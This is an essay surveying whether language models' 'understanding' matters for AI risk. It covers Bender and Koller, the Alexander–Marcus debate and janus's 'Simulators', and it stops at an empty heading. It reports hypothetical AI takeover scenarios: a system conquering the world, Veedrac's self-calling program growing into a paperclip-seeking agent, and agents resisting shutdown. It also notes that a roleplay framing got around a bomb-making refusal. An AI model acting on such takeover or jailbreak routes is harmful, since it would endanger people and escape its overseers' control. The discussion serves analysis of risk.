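# Why many AI safety and rationalist writers say it does not matter for risk whether language models understand

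## What "understanding" means in this dispute, and what is said not to matter

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Some linguists and computer scientists hold that such a model does not understand the language it produces, however fluent that language is. Writers who worry about a catastrophe from AI often reply that the danger is the same whether or not the model understands. This reply appears on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, and among researchers close to both. Members and outsiders call the community around these sites "rationalist".

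"Understand" has several meanings, and the claim that understanding does not matter for risk is much more plausible for some of them than for others. Some of the same writers also argue elsewhere that the models do understand, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### How training works

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. One page of the book's online supplement, *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, gives an example of next-token prediction, the first stage of training. A doctor's notes describe a patient who became confused and began to tremble on the third day in hospital, and the text breaks off just before the patient's ammonia level. The model must assign a probability to every possible next word. It gives 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal",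 which is the actual next word, and 10% to various other words.

The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. For "normal", that is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. If the doctor had written "elevated", it would have been −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. The program then shifts every parameter (the billions of numbers that fix the model's behaviour) very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Larger errors produce larger pushes. The raw score for "normal" is pushed up by 0.8, which is 1 minus 0.2, while the score for "elevated" is pushed down by 0.7 and the other words share a downward push of 0.1. A single correction changes the model very little, and developers repeat the procedure over trillions of words.

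Yudkowsky and Soares chose a medical report because the model has the harder job of guessing a measurement that the doctor only had to write down. Suppose reports like this one continue with "elevated" 70% of the time and "normal" 20% of the time. A model that always gave those odds would incur an average penalty of at least 0.80. To do better, it has to tell the patients apart, using whatever the earlier text reveals about symptoms, drugs and livers. Older programs that counted which word tended to follow the last two or three could not do this. Yudkowsky and Soares say that after enough training, a language model makes certain diagnoses better than most doctors.

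A model needs more training after this stage before it works as an assistant. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with no later training. It continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. In its training text, an answer rarely follows a fragment like that. Developers therefore train the model to treat instructions as instructions, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produces responses that score well on accuracy, usefulness and good behaviour.

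### What the critics deny

The most careful version of the denial that language models understand predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks, bytes and sounds. They argue that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, because nothing in its training data shows it what the forms are about, and that more data of the same sort would not help.

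They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, and it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" when the other describes a new coconut catapult. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a stick or a bear. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

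Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text, a limit that people who cite it tend to omit. They allow that photographs or other data linking words to things could supply some meaning, and that unit tests in computer code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, give a learner partial access to what the code does. Present-day models train on images and get feedback on whether their programs run, so the strict argument no longer applies to them. Bender and Koller also predict that a system with only form to learn from would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This is a claim about what a machine can do, which nobody in this dispute thinks is irrelevant.

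A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the famous phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They used the thesis about form in a wider case against ever larger models, which also covered the models' energy use, the prejudices in text scraped from the internet, and people's tendency to see meaning in synthetic prose. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, which is why the output differs from the training text.

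Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, still holds her position. In an October 2024 interview, published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*, she said that the models handle "only the form side of language", and that when their output is true or useful, "that's by chance". If she means that accuracy is a fluke, her claim is hard to reconcile with the medical example, since training raises the probability of what accurate reports contain. The claim is easier to defend if she means only that models are trained to predict likely text, and that their output is true when the likely text happens to be true. Some reply that people are parrots too. Bender answers in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities of human speech* that people reuse phrases with an intent to communicate and because the phrases mean something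 to them.

Her more recent work criticizes the vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't name a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping protein folding, chess and chatbots together creates the illusion of one flexible learner. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), she and Nanna Inie recommend describing systems by what people build and use them to do, and dropping metaphors about cognition. This partly resembles the advice of her opponents, who also prefer to talk about function. They disagree about agency, which Bender and Inie attribute only to the people who use a system.

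Her co-author Margaret Mitchell has since written a blog post that distinguishes language models from "AI systems" and still applies the phrase only to language models. Another co-author, Timnit Gebru, was a guest in November 2026 on Gil Duran's podcast episode *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. The dangers they discussed were the conduct of technology executives and the environmental toll of data centres that she considers largely unnecessary.

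### Four senses of the word

Asking whether a dog is conscious is similarly ambiguous. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe three things people may want to know when they ask this about their dog Rover: whether he really understands things or only runs through complicated instincts, whether he knows that he exists and can reflect on his own thinking, or whether he actually feels lonely when he yowls in an empty house. The argument over language models needs a finer division, because the first question, about "really understanding", combines several properties.

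Skilled performance is success on tasks a system was not trained on. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and behave, which the system uses to predict or plan. A system can get good results without one. Bender and Koller cite an experiment on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, which did surprisingly well on a test of following arguments. When the experimenters added negated versions of the test items, so that particular words no longer gave the answers away, BERT's score fell to chance. One could fairly object that BERT never had the skill, despite its good score. This is why the range of new tasks matters. The wider it is, the harder it is to explain success by giveaway words.

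Grasping meaning, as Bender and Koller define it, requires more than having a world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that it had formed a representation of the board, and when they altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. So the network had a world model of an Othello board. But the move lists didn't convey anyone's wishes or questions, and the network could not have picked out an Othello board in a photograph.

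Subjective experience is also a separate matter. Bender and Koller suggest that a system that has learned the meaning of English should be able to look at a picture and answer a question such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. A current model that accepts images can do this, but its success does not show whether it feels anything. Conversely, Rover very plausibly misses his owner, even though he cannot follow the question about the picture.

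People on both sides switch between these senses. The 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot mentions meaning but not experience. In the later interview, Bender says that some people take the phrase to mean that a model "has no inner life", and adds that this is true and is what she and her coauthors mean by it. Accepting that a model has no inner life does not commit a reader to any view on whether it can diagnose a patient.

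### The claim itself

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses whether ChatGPT has "real understanding". It notes that ChatGPT does some complex tasks very well and others badly, and that it does well on many that were not in its training. Yudkowsky and Soares write that at some point the question "starts to feel like quibbling over definitions". They argue that the capabilities AIs have now, and are likely to have in the coming months and years, are what matter for human survival. They treat consciousness in much the same way. Their best guess is that today's AIs are probably not conscious, though they grow less certain every year, and the book's argument does not depend on that guess. They point out that a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs.

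Put exactly, the irrelevance claim is this: settling whether language models understand would not change a sound estimate of how dangerous they are.

The claim can be stated in terms of probability. Let C stand for everything a system can do and does do, and U for whether it understands. The claim is then that P(harm | C, U) = P(harm | C), meaning that once C is known, learning U does not change the probability of harm. This cannot apply to understanding in the sense of skilled performance, because skilled performance is part of C. Yudkowsky and Soares's verdict about quibbling also depends on skilled performance. They reach it because ChatGPT copes with new tasks, and they would have no grounds for it if ChatGPT failed at them. The equation also assumes that C is known. For next year's models, or for situations in which nobody has yet tried a system out, C is a guess, and a fact about how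 the system works internally might improve that guess.

Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer janus and the AI researcher Samuel Bowman have all published arguments that support some version of the view. These people are prominent enough that the view can be called familiar among AI safety and rationalist writers, but their texts don't show what share of the group holds it.

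### A different reply: the models do understand

SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls the core claim of the parrots paper "either irrelevant or completely wrong". These are two quite different replies. Calling the claim wrong means taking a position on what goes on inside the models, and that position could be mistaken.

Alexander takes this second line in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026). He thinks the critics confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about sex. One level down, according to the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. Someone who learned arithmetic partly this way still just does arithmetic. Alexander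 sees the same levels in a language model. A company aims at profit, next-token prediction shapes the network, and the resulting network does whatever turned out to work.

His example of what turned out to work comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. Giving each position its own dimension would take a hundred dimensions for a hundred-character line, while a single dimension that rose with the count would be too coarse. Claude instead uses about six dimensions, with the positions arranged along a twisting curve. It compares the current count with the line's length by, in effect, rotating one curve against another, a mechanism that looks nothing like a table of which word usually follows which.

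This seriously weakens the inference from "trained to predict the next word" to "only ever does shallow word statistics". It gives less support to the positive conclusion, because counting characters is a narrow task and Alexander says only that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world model. He also describes the parallel with predictive coding as close but not exact. The argument provides little evidence about subjective experience, which he leaves open with an "if".

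Piper's article for The Argument reaches a similar conclusion from more practical evidence. It responds to a June 2025 *Atlantic* piece in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Besides making the point about later training, Piper observes that a current model will produce deliberately *unlikely* text on request, which suggests that it can use its ability to predict text in more than one way. Piper also describes tasks that Claude completed. Asked to find a model without instruction training and install it on an ordinary work computer, Claude had GPT-2 running within five minutes. In another window, Claude was modifying a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found the screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it.

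One commenter objected that every language model remains a next-token predictor at every stage, and that further training only shifts the probabilities. This correctly describes the output, since the finished assistant still produces a probability for each possible next token. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities no longer estimate how some existing document continues. They are higher for text that earned a high score, which can include text that fixes a crashed game.

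Only one of Piper's two arguments depends on what happens inside the models. If researchers showed that Claude has nothing resembling a world model, Piper would have to stop calling it smart in some senses of the word, and Alexander would have to give up a good part of his essay. But the game would still run, which is all a defender of the irrelevance claim would need.

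## The argument from capability: Scott Alexander, Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky

The argument for setting understanding aside applies the point about the repaired video game to disasters. Pieced together from what Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares have written, it has three premises:

- Harm depends on what a system does.
- People can measure or forecast what a system can do without deciding whether it understands.
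- Lacking understanding would not by itself prevent a system from doing the harmful things.

If all three claims are true, someone can estimate the danger without settling whether language models understand. Almost nobody in this dispute denies that harm depends on what a system does, but the other two claims are contested. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who debated this with Alexander in June 2022, thinks that a system without a model of the world will fail at many things, and that anyone forecasting its abilities should take this into account.

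### Intelligence as a kind of work

Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about measurement with a definition of intelligence. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of their book's supplement, they imagine asking a physicist what an engine is. The physicist might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, then define an engine as anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion, which is almost all that rocket engines and hamster muscles have in common. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence as whatever does the work of intelligence, and they divide that work into prediction and steering.

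They argue that there is essentially one good way to score predictions. Suppose a system is 80% sure that the sky outside is blue. If its developers award it points equal to whatever number it attaches to the true answer, it will learn to attach an astronomically large number to everything. They can require the numbers to add up to 100%, but then bluffing pays. Putting all 100% on blue earns 0.8 points on average, while honestly reporting 80% and 20% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second product.)

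The remedy is to score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, which is the training penalty from the medical example with its sign reversed. The honest report of 80% now averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Claiming 99% averages about −0.93, and claiming 100% risks an infinite loss. Some other rules also reward honest reports, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether "blue and dry" is one question or two, first colour and then wetness. Two systems with the same information should therefore give increasingly similar predictions as they improve, whatever they are made of.

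Steering is different because the destination can vary independently of skill. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which they summarise, roughly, as the result that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function, which sets how it trades one outcome against another. Observation can show that the probabilities were poor, but not that the utility function was.

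This definition works well for systems that people can already test. The chess program Stockfish beats every human, and nobody needs a theory of chess understanding to find that out. The definition is less help in predicting how a system will behave in untried conditions. An engineer who knows that a car engine burns fuel with oxygen from the air can predict, before anyone launches one, that it will stop in space, and that a rocket engine won't, because a rocket carries its own oxygen. A high score for competence also doesn't show what outcome a system is steering toward.

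Yudkowsky had already argued in his LessWrong post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a language model could become very capable without thinking as people do. He noted that text on the internet probably includes lists giving the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote such a list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it has to factor the product, which is vastly harder when the primes are large. Predicting human text can therefore require more ability than the people who wrote it had. Because the task differs from being a human and is harder, Yudkowsky wrote, it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking the way humans do.

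Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky had drawn conclusions about what the model can do from what its training task rewards. A task can reward factoring indefinitely without any network learning to do it, and Yudkowsky said that GPT obviously would not manage it for large primes. The objection still leaves him the point that training on human-written text is no reason to expect a model's abilities to stop at human level.

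### The exchange of June 2022

Alexander opened with *My Bet* (2022), in which he tested an advanced version of GPT-3 on simple prompts that earlier models had failed. Nine came from a list Marcus published in January 2020 of prompts that GPT-2 continued absurdly. In one, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly the answers are graded. Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, from a later article by Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6. The original had continued a story about adding a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice with the drinker's death, an error the newer version didn't repeat. Alexander expected such errors to keep disappearing as models grew, though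 he allowed that Marcus might still be right that some ingredient was missing.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the answers had improved but the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", remained. More text gave the system more word sequences to match, which Marcus did not consider genuine comprehension. He also passed on a good criticism from Davis, that Alexander had retested only the prompts the older version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that had got worse. A model that answers every question correctly half the time, at random, would seem to improve from zero to 50% if it were retested only on its failures, even though it had not changed. When Davis ran the full set, the improvement was far smaller.

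Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He had claimed that particular mistakes would disappear in the next version, which could be true even if a determined critic found new ones. Marcus later called it a "sucker bet" and said Alexander had been wise to decline.

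Alexander's second post contains two different answers to Marcus, and people who cite it tend to run them together.

Alexander argued that scaling may produce world models. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, which he called the irresponsible answer because nobody knows how to make the comparison. On those figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and could sort of reason, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He couldn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized model would fail.

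Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old he knew, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. If mistakes like GPT-3's prove that a mind has no world model, the child presumably had none either, even though she wasn't missing any part of the brain that adults have. Alexander suspected that enough pattern-matching turns into world-modelling, and said he was "close to 50-50" on whether this was true. One child and a short list of questions are weak evidence, but they do cast doubt on the assumption that a world model is either present or absent.

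### The alien archaeologists

Alexander's other answer is that even if Marcus is right and language models aren't doing what humans do, what they do may be powerful and dangerous anyway. He asks the reader to suppose that a future GPT-X has taken over the world and killed everyone. Thousands of years later, alien archaeologists note that its training data included Alexander the Great and Caesar. They conclude that it never showed any true intelligence and was only matching patterns in what those men did, adjusted for the difference between ancient and modern times. Scott Alexander responds, "So . . . what?"

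Alexander's story is a vivid and strong argument that a lack of understanding would not by itself prevent harm, even if an AI were "only pattern-matching". But Alexander stipulates the takeover: the archaeologists arrive after GPT-X has organised a conquest, so the story doesn't show whether pattern-matching could have got it that far.

He does give some historical support for this. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. IBM's Deep Blue later beat a grandmaster but couldn't even play checkers. People have repeatedly said that a task required general intelligence, and then a machine without any has done it. This is a reason to distrust confident lists of what a system without understanding can never do, but it doesn't show that taking over the world also requires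 less general intelligence than people think.

Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, without mentioning the archaeologists. He objected that Alexander had described him as claiming that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end, when he considered them only evidence, and he listed other researchers who shared his doubts. Most of the reply deals with five forecasts Alexander attached to his post. Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation (explicit operations on stored propositions, as in older AI programs) at 80%. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 was just a bigger GPT-3 and could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and tell people when to laugh. Alexander changed the word "proves", compared their odds in *Open Thread 228*, and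 stopped there, remarking that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days.

### Whether a missing world model limits what a system can do

Marcus could accept the archaeologists' verdict and still think that GPT-X would never have got near a conquest. In the notation used earlier, with C for what a system can do and does do, and U for whether it understands (here, whether it has a world model):

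P(harm | U) = Σ P(harm | C) × P(C | U)

The sum is over every level of capability the system might have. In Alexander's story, a system at a given level of capability is equally dangerous with or without understanding, which is a claim about P(harm | C). Marcus's objection is about P(C | U), the chance that the system reaches that level in the first place.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a system able to run a long campaign against humanity has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a system without that ability has none. If next year's model has a 50% chance of acquiring the ability with a world model and a 2% chance without one, the risk is 5% with a world model and 0.2% without. Once testers have established that the model has the ability, the risk is 10% whether or not it has a world model.

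At a 2023 roundtable with Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Marcus gave his favourite piece of evidence (transcribed by Aaronson in *Will AI Destroy Us?*). GPT-4 had been trained on the rules of chess and a great many games. It played acceptably for about fifteen moves, while it could rely on memorised openings, but then played badly and made illegal moves. Others still conclude that language models are a dead end. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, was saying so in July 2026 (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Even on LessWrong, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post on prediction endorsed its argument but expected language models to be a dead end.

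The obvious reply is that forecasts made on this basis have done badly. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that GPT-3 could not represent intentions, which was why nobody used it to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs. Language models now do all three every day. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers for well over a century. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

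Such a record could mean either that world models were never needed or that the systems acquired them, as Alexander's scaling answer allowed. In the second case, Marcus was right that capability depends on world models but wrong about how hard they would be to get.

Marcus now leans towards something like this himself. He wrote *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026, the day results for OpenAI's new model appeared, and called the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle environments, had found that GPT-6 Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels in its latest test, and that it built compact symbolic descriptions of each environment as it went. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He still thought the key question was how robust this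 ability is. He expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers can be checked.

If that reading is right, the history counts against the irrelevance claim in one respect, because knowing in 2022 whether larger networks would form world models would have improved forecasts. Marcus applies the same reasoning to GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that knowing so little about how it works leaves him less confident about what it can do and what new risks it may bring. A defender of the claim could answer that Alexander did rather well in 2022 by extending the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though he was only about 50% confident about the networks' inner workings. That is a fair answer for as long as the trend continues.

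### Danger from systems that understand too little

Marcus thinks language models are unreliable because they lack a world model, and that unreliable systems are dangerous when people give them power. His example at the roundtable was a Tesla that ran slowly into a jet while its owner was summoning it across a parking lot, a crash a human driver would have avoided. He said such cars probably drive better than humans in ordinary traffic but do much worse in odd situations.

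Marcus and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about GPT-4's refusal to explain how to build a bomb, which a user could sometimes get around by asking for a play with a bomb-maker in it. Marcus said that GPT-4 didn't really understand the constraint. Yudkowsky replied that developers would solve this before the world ended: "The AI that kills everyone will know the difference." If they couldn't, he said, there would be no extinction-level problem, "because the AI is still stupid". Marcus said that this would still leave a catastrophe-level problem, and Yudkowsky shrugged. Marcus worried about "mediocre intelligence that is greatly empowered", which could lead, for instance, to an accidental nuclear war caused by misinformation and by systems that people had given too much responsibility.

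Yudkowsky here made understanding, in the sense of skilled performance, a condition of the disaster he fears most. He thought it an open question whether a system that knows perfectly well what its operators want will care about it. The same deficit therefore has opposite effects on the risks these two men describe, because a system that can't tell a screenplay from a recipe is less likely to outwit humanity and more likely to blunder.

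Someone who holds the irrelevance claim can answer much of Marcus's worry by pointing out that unreliability is itself behaviour. An army that knows how often a system misreads a radar screen can decide to keep it away from missiles without settling whether it understands. This reply works for common errors but badly for the jet in the parking lot, because nobody measures a failure rate for situations that nobody has thought of. There, a belief about what the system does or doesn't represent may be all that anyone has to go on. Diagnosing the cause of errors also helps in predicting whether they will last. Yudkowsky said at the roundtable that he wouldn't be very surprised if some language models had stopped making things up by 2025. Marcus said that he would be, and his prediction was the better one. In February 2025 he reported in Fortune (2025) that a mathematician had found massive fabrications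 in OpenAI's Deep Research, and that Grok 3 was still unreliable despite having fifteen times the computing power of Grok 2.

### Alexander's five forecasts in late 2026

Three of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability.

| Forecast (June 2022) | Alexander | Marcus | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Basically agreed | True |
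| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example one that beats a ten-year-old on such questions | 66% | Too vague to bet on | True of the example; Marcus still expects real-world errors |
| What most people agree is AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" too loose | Open, leaning Alexander's way |
| It will also involve no paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding symbolic systems | 66% | 20% | Open and disputed |
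| It will involve no paradigm shift at all, beyond extras such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% | 10% | Open; depends on what counts as a shift |

On practical reasoning, GPT-4 had already solved fifteen of the problems that Marcus had used to show GPT-3's weaknesses, and language models would now easily beat a ten-year-old. The forecasts about AGI can't be judged until most people agree that AGI exists. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has claimed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, but Marcus rejects the claim. In September, Marcus noted that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks on which he and Miles Brundage had bet at the end of 2024.

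Marcus accepted the bets on symbolic systems and on paradigm shifts, but he and Alexander never settled terms. In 2022 Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger architecture, with a memory for symbolic propositions that the system could read and write. GPT-6 Astra's notes on its puzzles, which recorded details such as the current level and the lengths of the mechanisms, look a little like that. Alexander's wording, however, excludes only symbolic systems that people add deliberately. The evidence therefore favours Marcus if OpenAI's engineers built a symbolic component, and Alexander if the network learned to keep such notes in training. The puzzle scores would look the same in either case. Even if the network learned it in training, Marcus would be no closer to having to make the video he promised, since a model trained that way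 is hardly a GPT-3 that is "just bigger".

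## Whether an AI that only plays a role can do real harm: janus's "Simulators"

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, janus published "Simulators" on LessWrong, an essay about what kind of thing a language model is. It focuses on models trained only to predict the next token, which janus calls GPT for short. janus argues that such a model has no aims of its own beyond prediction, but can produce characters that have other aims. Someone could therefore object to AI catastrophe scenarios by saying that a chatbot that threatens a person is only acting out a story.

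### Simulators and simulacra

Before language models worked well, people who wrote about AI risk sorted the AIs they imagined into a few types. An agent acts to achieve some goal, an oracle answers questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one particular job. janus considers each type and concludes that none fits GPT.

GPT isn't much like an agent, because it will write a character with one goal and then a character with the opposite goal, and it doesn't try to keep a scene from ending. It isn't an oracle either, since it may follow a question with a wrong answer or another question. janus cites one user who reported getting the correct answer only after telling the model to simulate a supersmart version of itself. GPT was also bad at carrying out commands, as a genie would. When Alexander told an early model to write a poem about trees, it bungled the job. People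 used GPT as a tool for drafting text and code, but it wasn't trained specifically for either task.

janus's alternative starts from how GPT generates text. A program takes the model's probabilities for the next token, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The simulator is the model, a fixed rule that turns the text so far into probabilities. A simulacrum is a character or process that appears in the text as the rule runs. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, since another student passed under the same laws.

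Suppose GPT is given the start of a story in which Marta is driving a van with cigarettes hidden behind a false wall, and Officer Horvat has just stopped her at the border. To continue the story well, GPT has to give Marta a lie that fits her papers, and then perhaps let Horvat notice that the van is shorter inside than outside. The same parameters produce what both characters say and do.

Training doesn't reward GPT for favouring either character. Suppose smugglers in stories like this get caught 70% of the time, and a single word determines whether Marta is caught. Under the logarithmic penalty used in training, a model that gives "caught" a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model biased towards Marta that gave it 30% would average 0.95, and one biased towards Horvat that gave it 90% would average 0.76. Training would push both towards 70%.

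janus concludes that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. Horvat can be a fool even if the model isn't. janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis, after the older thesis that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal.

### Harm without a motive

Part of the essay supports the claim that understanding doesn't matter for risk. GPT can act like an agent, janus writes, "and aren't actions what ultimately matter?" The characters GPT plays can plan, persuade and test hypotheses, and janus thinks it would be foolish to dismiss them because the network behind them "only cares about predicting the next word". If someone connects the model to an email account and Marta's lie reaches a customs office, a real officer has to deal with it.

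janus cites an essay from earlier that year, Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), which imagines a text predictor with no wants and no memory. It can manage only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

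The owner sensibly doesn't run it. If the owner had, Veedrac says, it might have crashed or placed a dozen annoying orders. Or one of the calls to the model might have returned code to fix the poor coordination between the pieces, with later calls improving on that code until the whole thing became a powerful agent pursuing paperclips. This could happen without any part of the model wanting it, because the model is good at finding answers that work, and an agent is one such answer. Veedrac calls this general ability to find effective answers "optimality", and thinks it is the source of the danger, with agents as the means by which it does damage. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend calling another model.

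The argument is persuasive about motives, since the program is a crude agent whether or not the model that wrote it wanted anything. It is weaker on how the program gets from a dozen orders to a catastrophe. Veedrac admits that a lot has to go right for the code not to break, then supposes that a smart enough model would manage it. One commenter on Veedrac's essay complained that it presented an intuition as an argument, and that agency and optimising power are not independent on any reasonable definition. The owner's caution was also a bigger safeguard in 2022 than it is now, because people now routinely let models run code the models wrote, as Piper did when Claude repaired the video game.

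### Why the kind of system still matters

janus also thinks that what GPT is affects which dangers to expect, and this part of the essay counts against the irrelevance claim. Consider an agent that really wanted to predict text accurately. It would have reason to make the world's text more predictable, to acquire more computing power and to stop anyone switching it off. janus expects none of this from GPT. During prediction training the model never acts on its own output, and nobody scores the consequences of what it writes.

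Alexander writes in his January 2023 review of the essay that a person who had to predict the text of an old manuscript might call the librarian at Oxford and ask what it says. GPT could probably explain how to make such a call, but it just predicts the text.

If janus is right, two systems that write equally good plans could carry different risks. The worry with an agent is what it will do to serve its own goal, while the worry with GPT is which characters its users, or its own continuations, will bring into the text. The distinction also affects estimates of capability, because a test measures one simulacrum and another prompt may produce a more capable one. janus cites a result in which presenting a list-sorting task as Python code raised GPT-3's accuracy by 400%, so treating the first score as the model's limit would have badly underestimated it.

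All this depends, as janus says, on the network having learned only to predict. janus leaves open whether training might instead produce a network with some other goal that happens to predict well. A LessWrong reviewer, drawing on Yudkowsky's point about prime numbers, objected that GPT mostly doesn't work by simulating whatever produced its training text. If a model has to factor the product of two primes, imagining someone multiplying them doesn't help. janus's defenders reply that "simulation" refers to the text unfolding one token at a time, not to a model of the Earth inside GPT. That answers the objection, but then calling GPT a simulator doesn't explain how it makes its predictions.

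### What further training changes

Alexander first thought that ChatGPT's extra training had turned a simulator into something like an oracle or a genie. After reading janus, he decided that ChatGPT was still simulating, but now simulated a single character, the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If OpenAI had rewarded it for saying it was Darth Vader, it would have said that instead.

He didn't find this reassuring. A simulated agent can have bad goals for all the usual reasons. An assistant devoted to helping, for example, might take over the world to help people who would rather be left alone. He also wasn't sure the simulator idea gave any more insight into alignment than thinking about agents directly. That doubt brings him close to the irrelevance claim, at least for a model trained to play one agent all the time.

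How far the trained assistant is still janus's simulator depends on the training. In the discussion under the essay, janus pointed to a mathematical result about reinforcement learning that includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Write r(x) for the reward of a response x, and β for the weight of the penalty. The ideal outcome of this training is

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

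When β is 1, this has the same form as ordinary updating on evidence. The new model is the old simulator with one more piece of information, roughly that the text is of a kind that raters like. But janus noted that developers used far smaller values of β, such as 0.001. If a response had a 1% chance and earns 0.1 more reward than every alternative, its chance rises to about 1.1% with β at 1, but to practically 100% with β at 0.001. janus compared this to updating on the same evidence a thousand times, and added that real training stops well short of the ideal outcome.

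Later training makes the simulator description fit even less well. janus expected no power-seeking because prediction training never scores the consequences of what a model does. Developers now reward models for finishing long tasks, which does score those consequences. The argument may still be sound for a model trained only to predict, but the agents that companies sell in 2026 have also been trained on tasks.

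### "It is only acting out a story"

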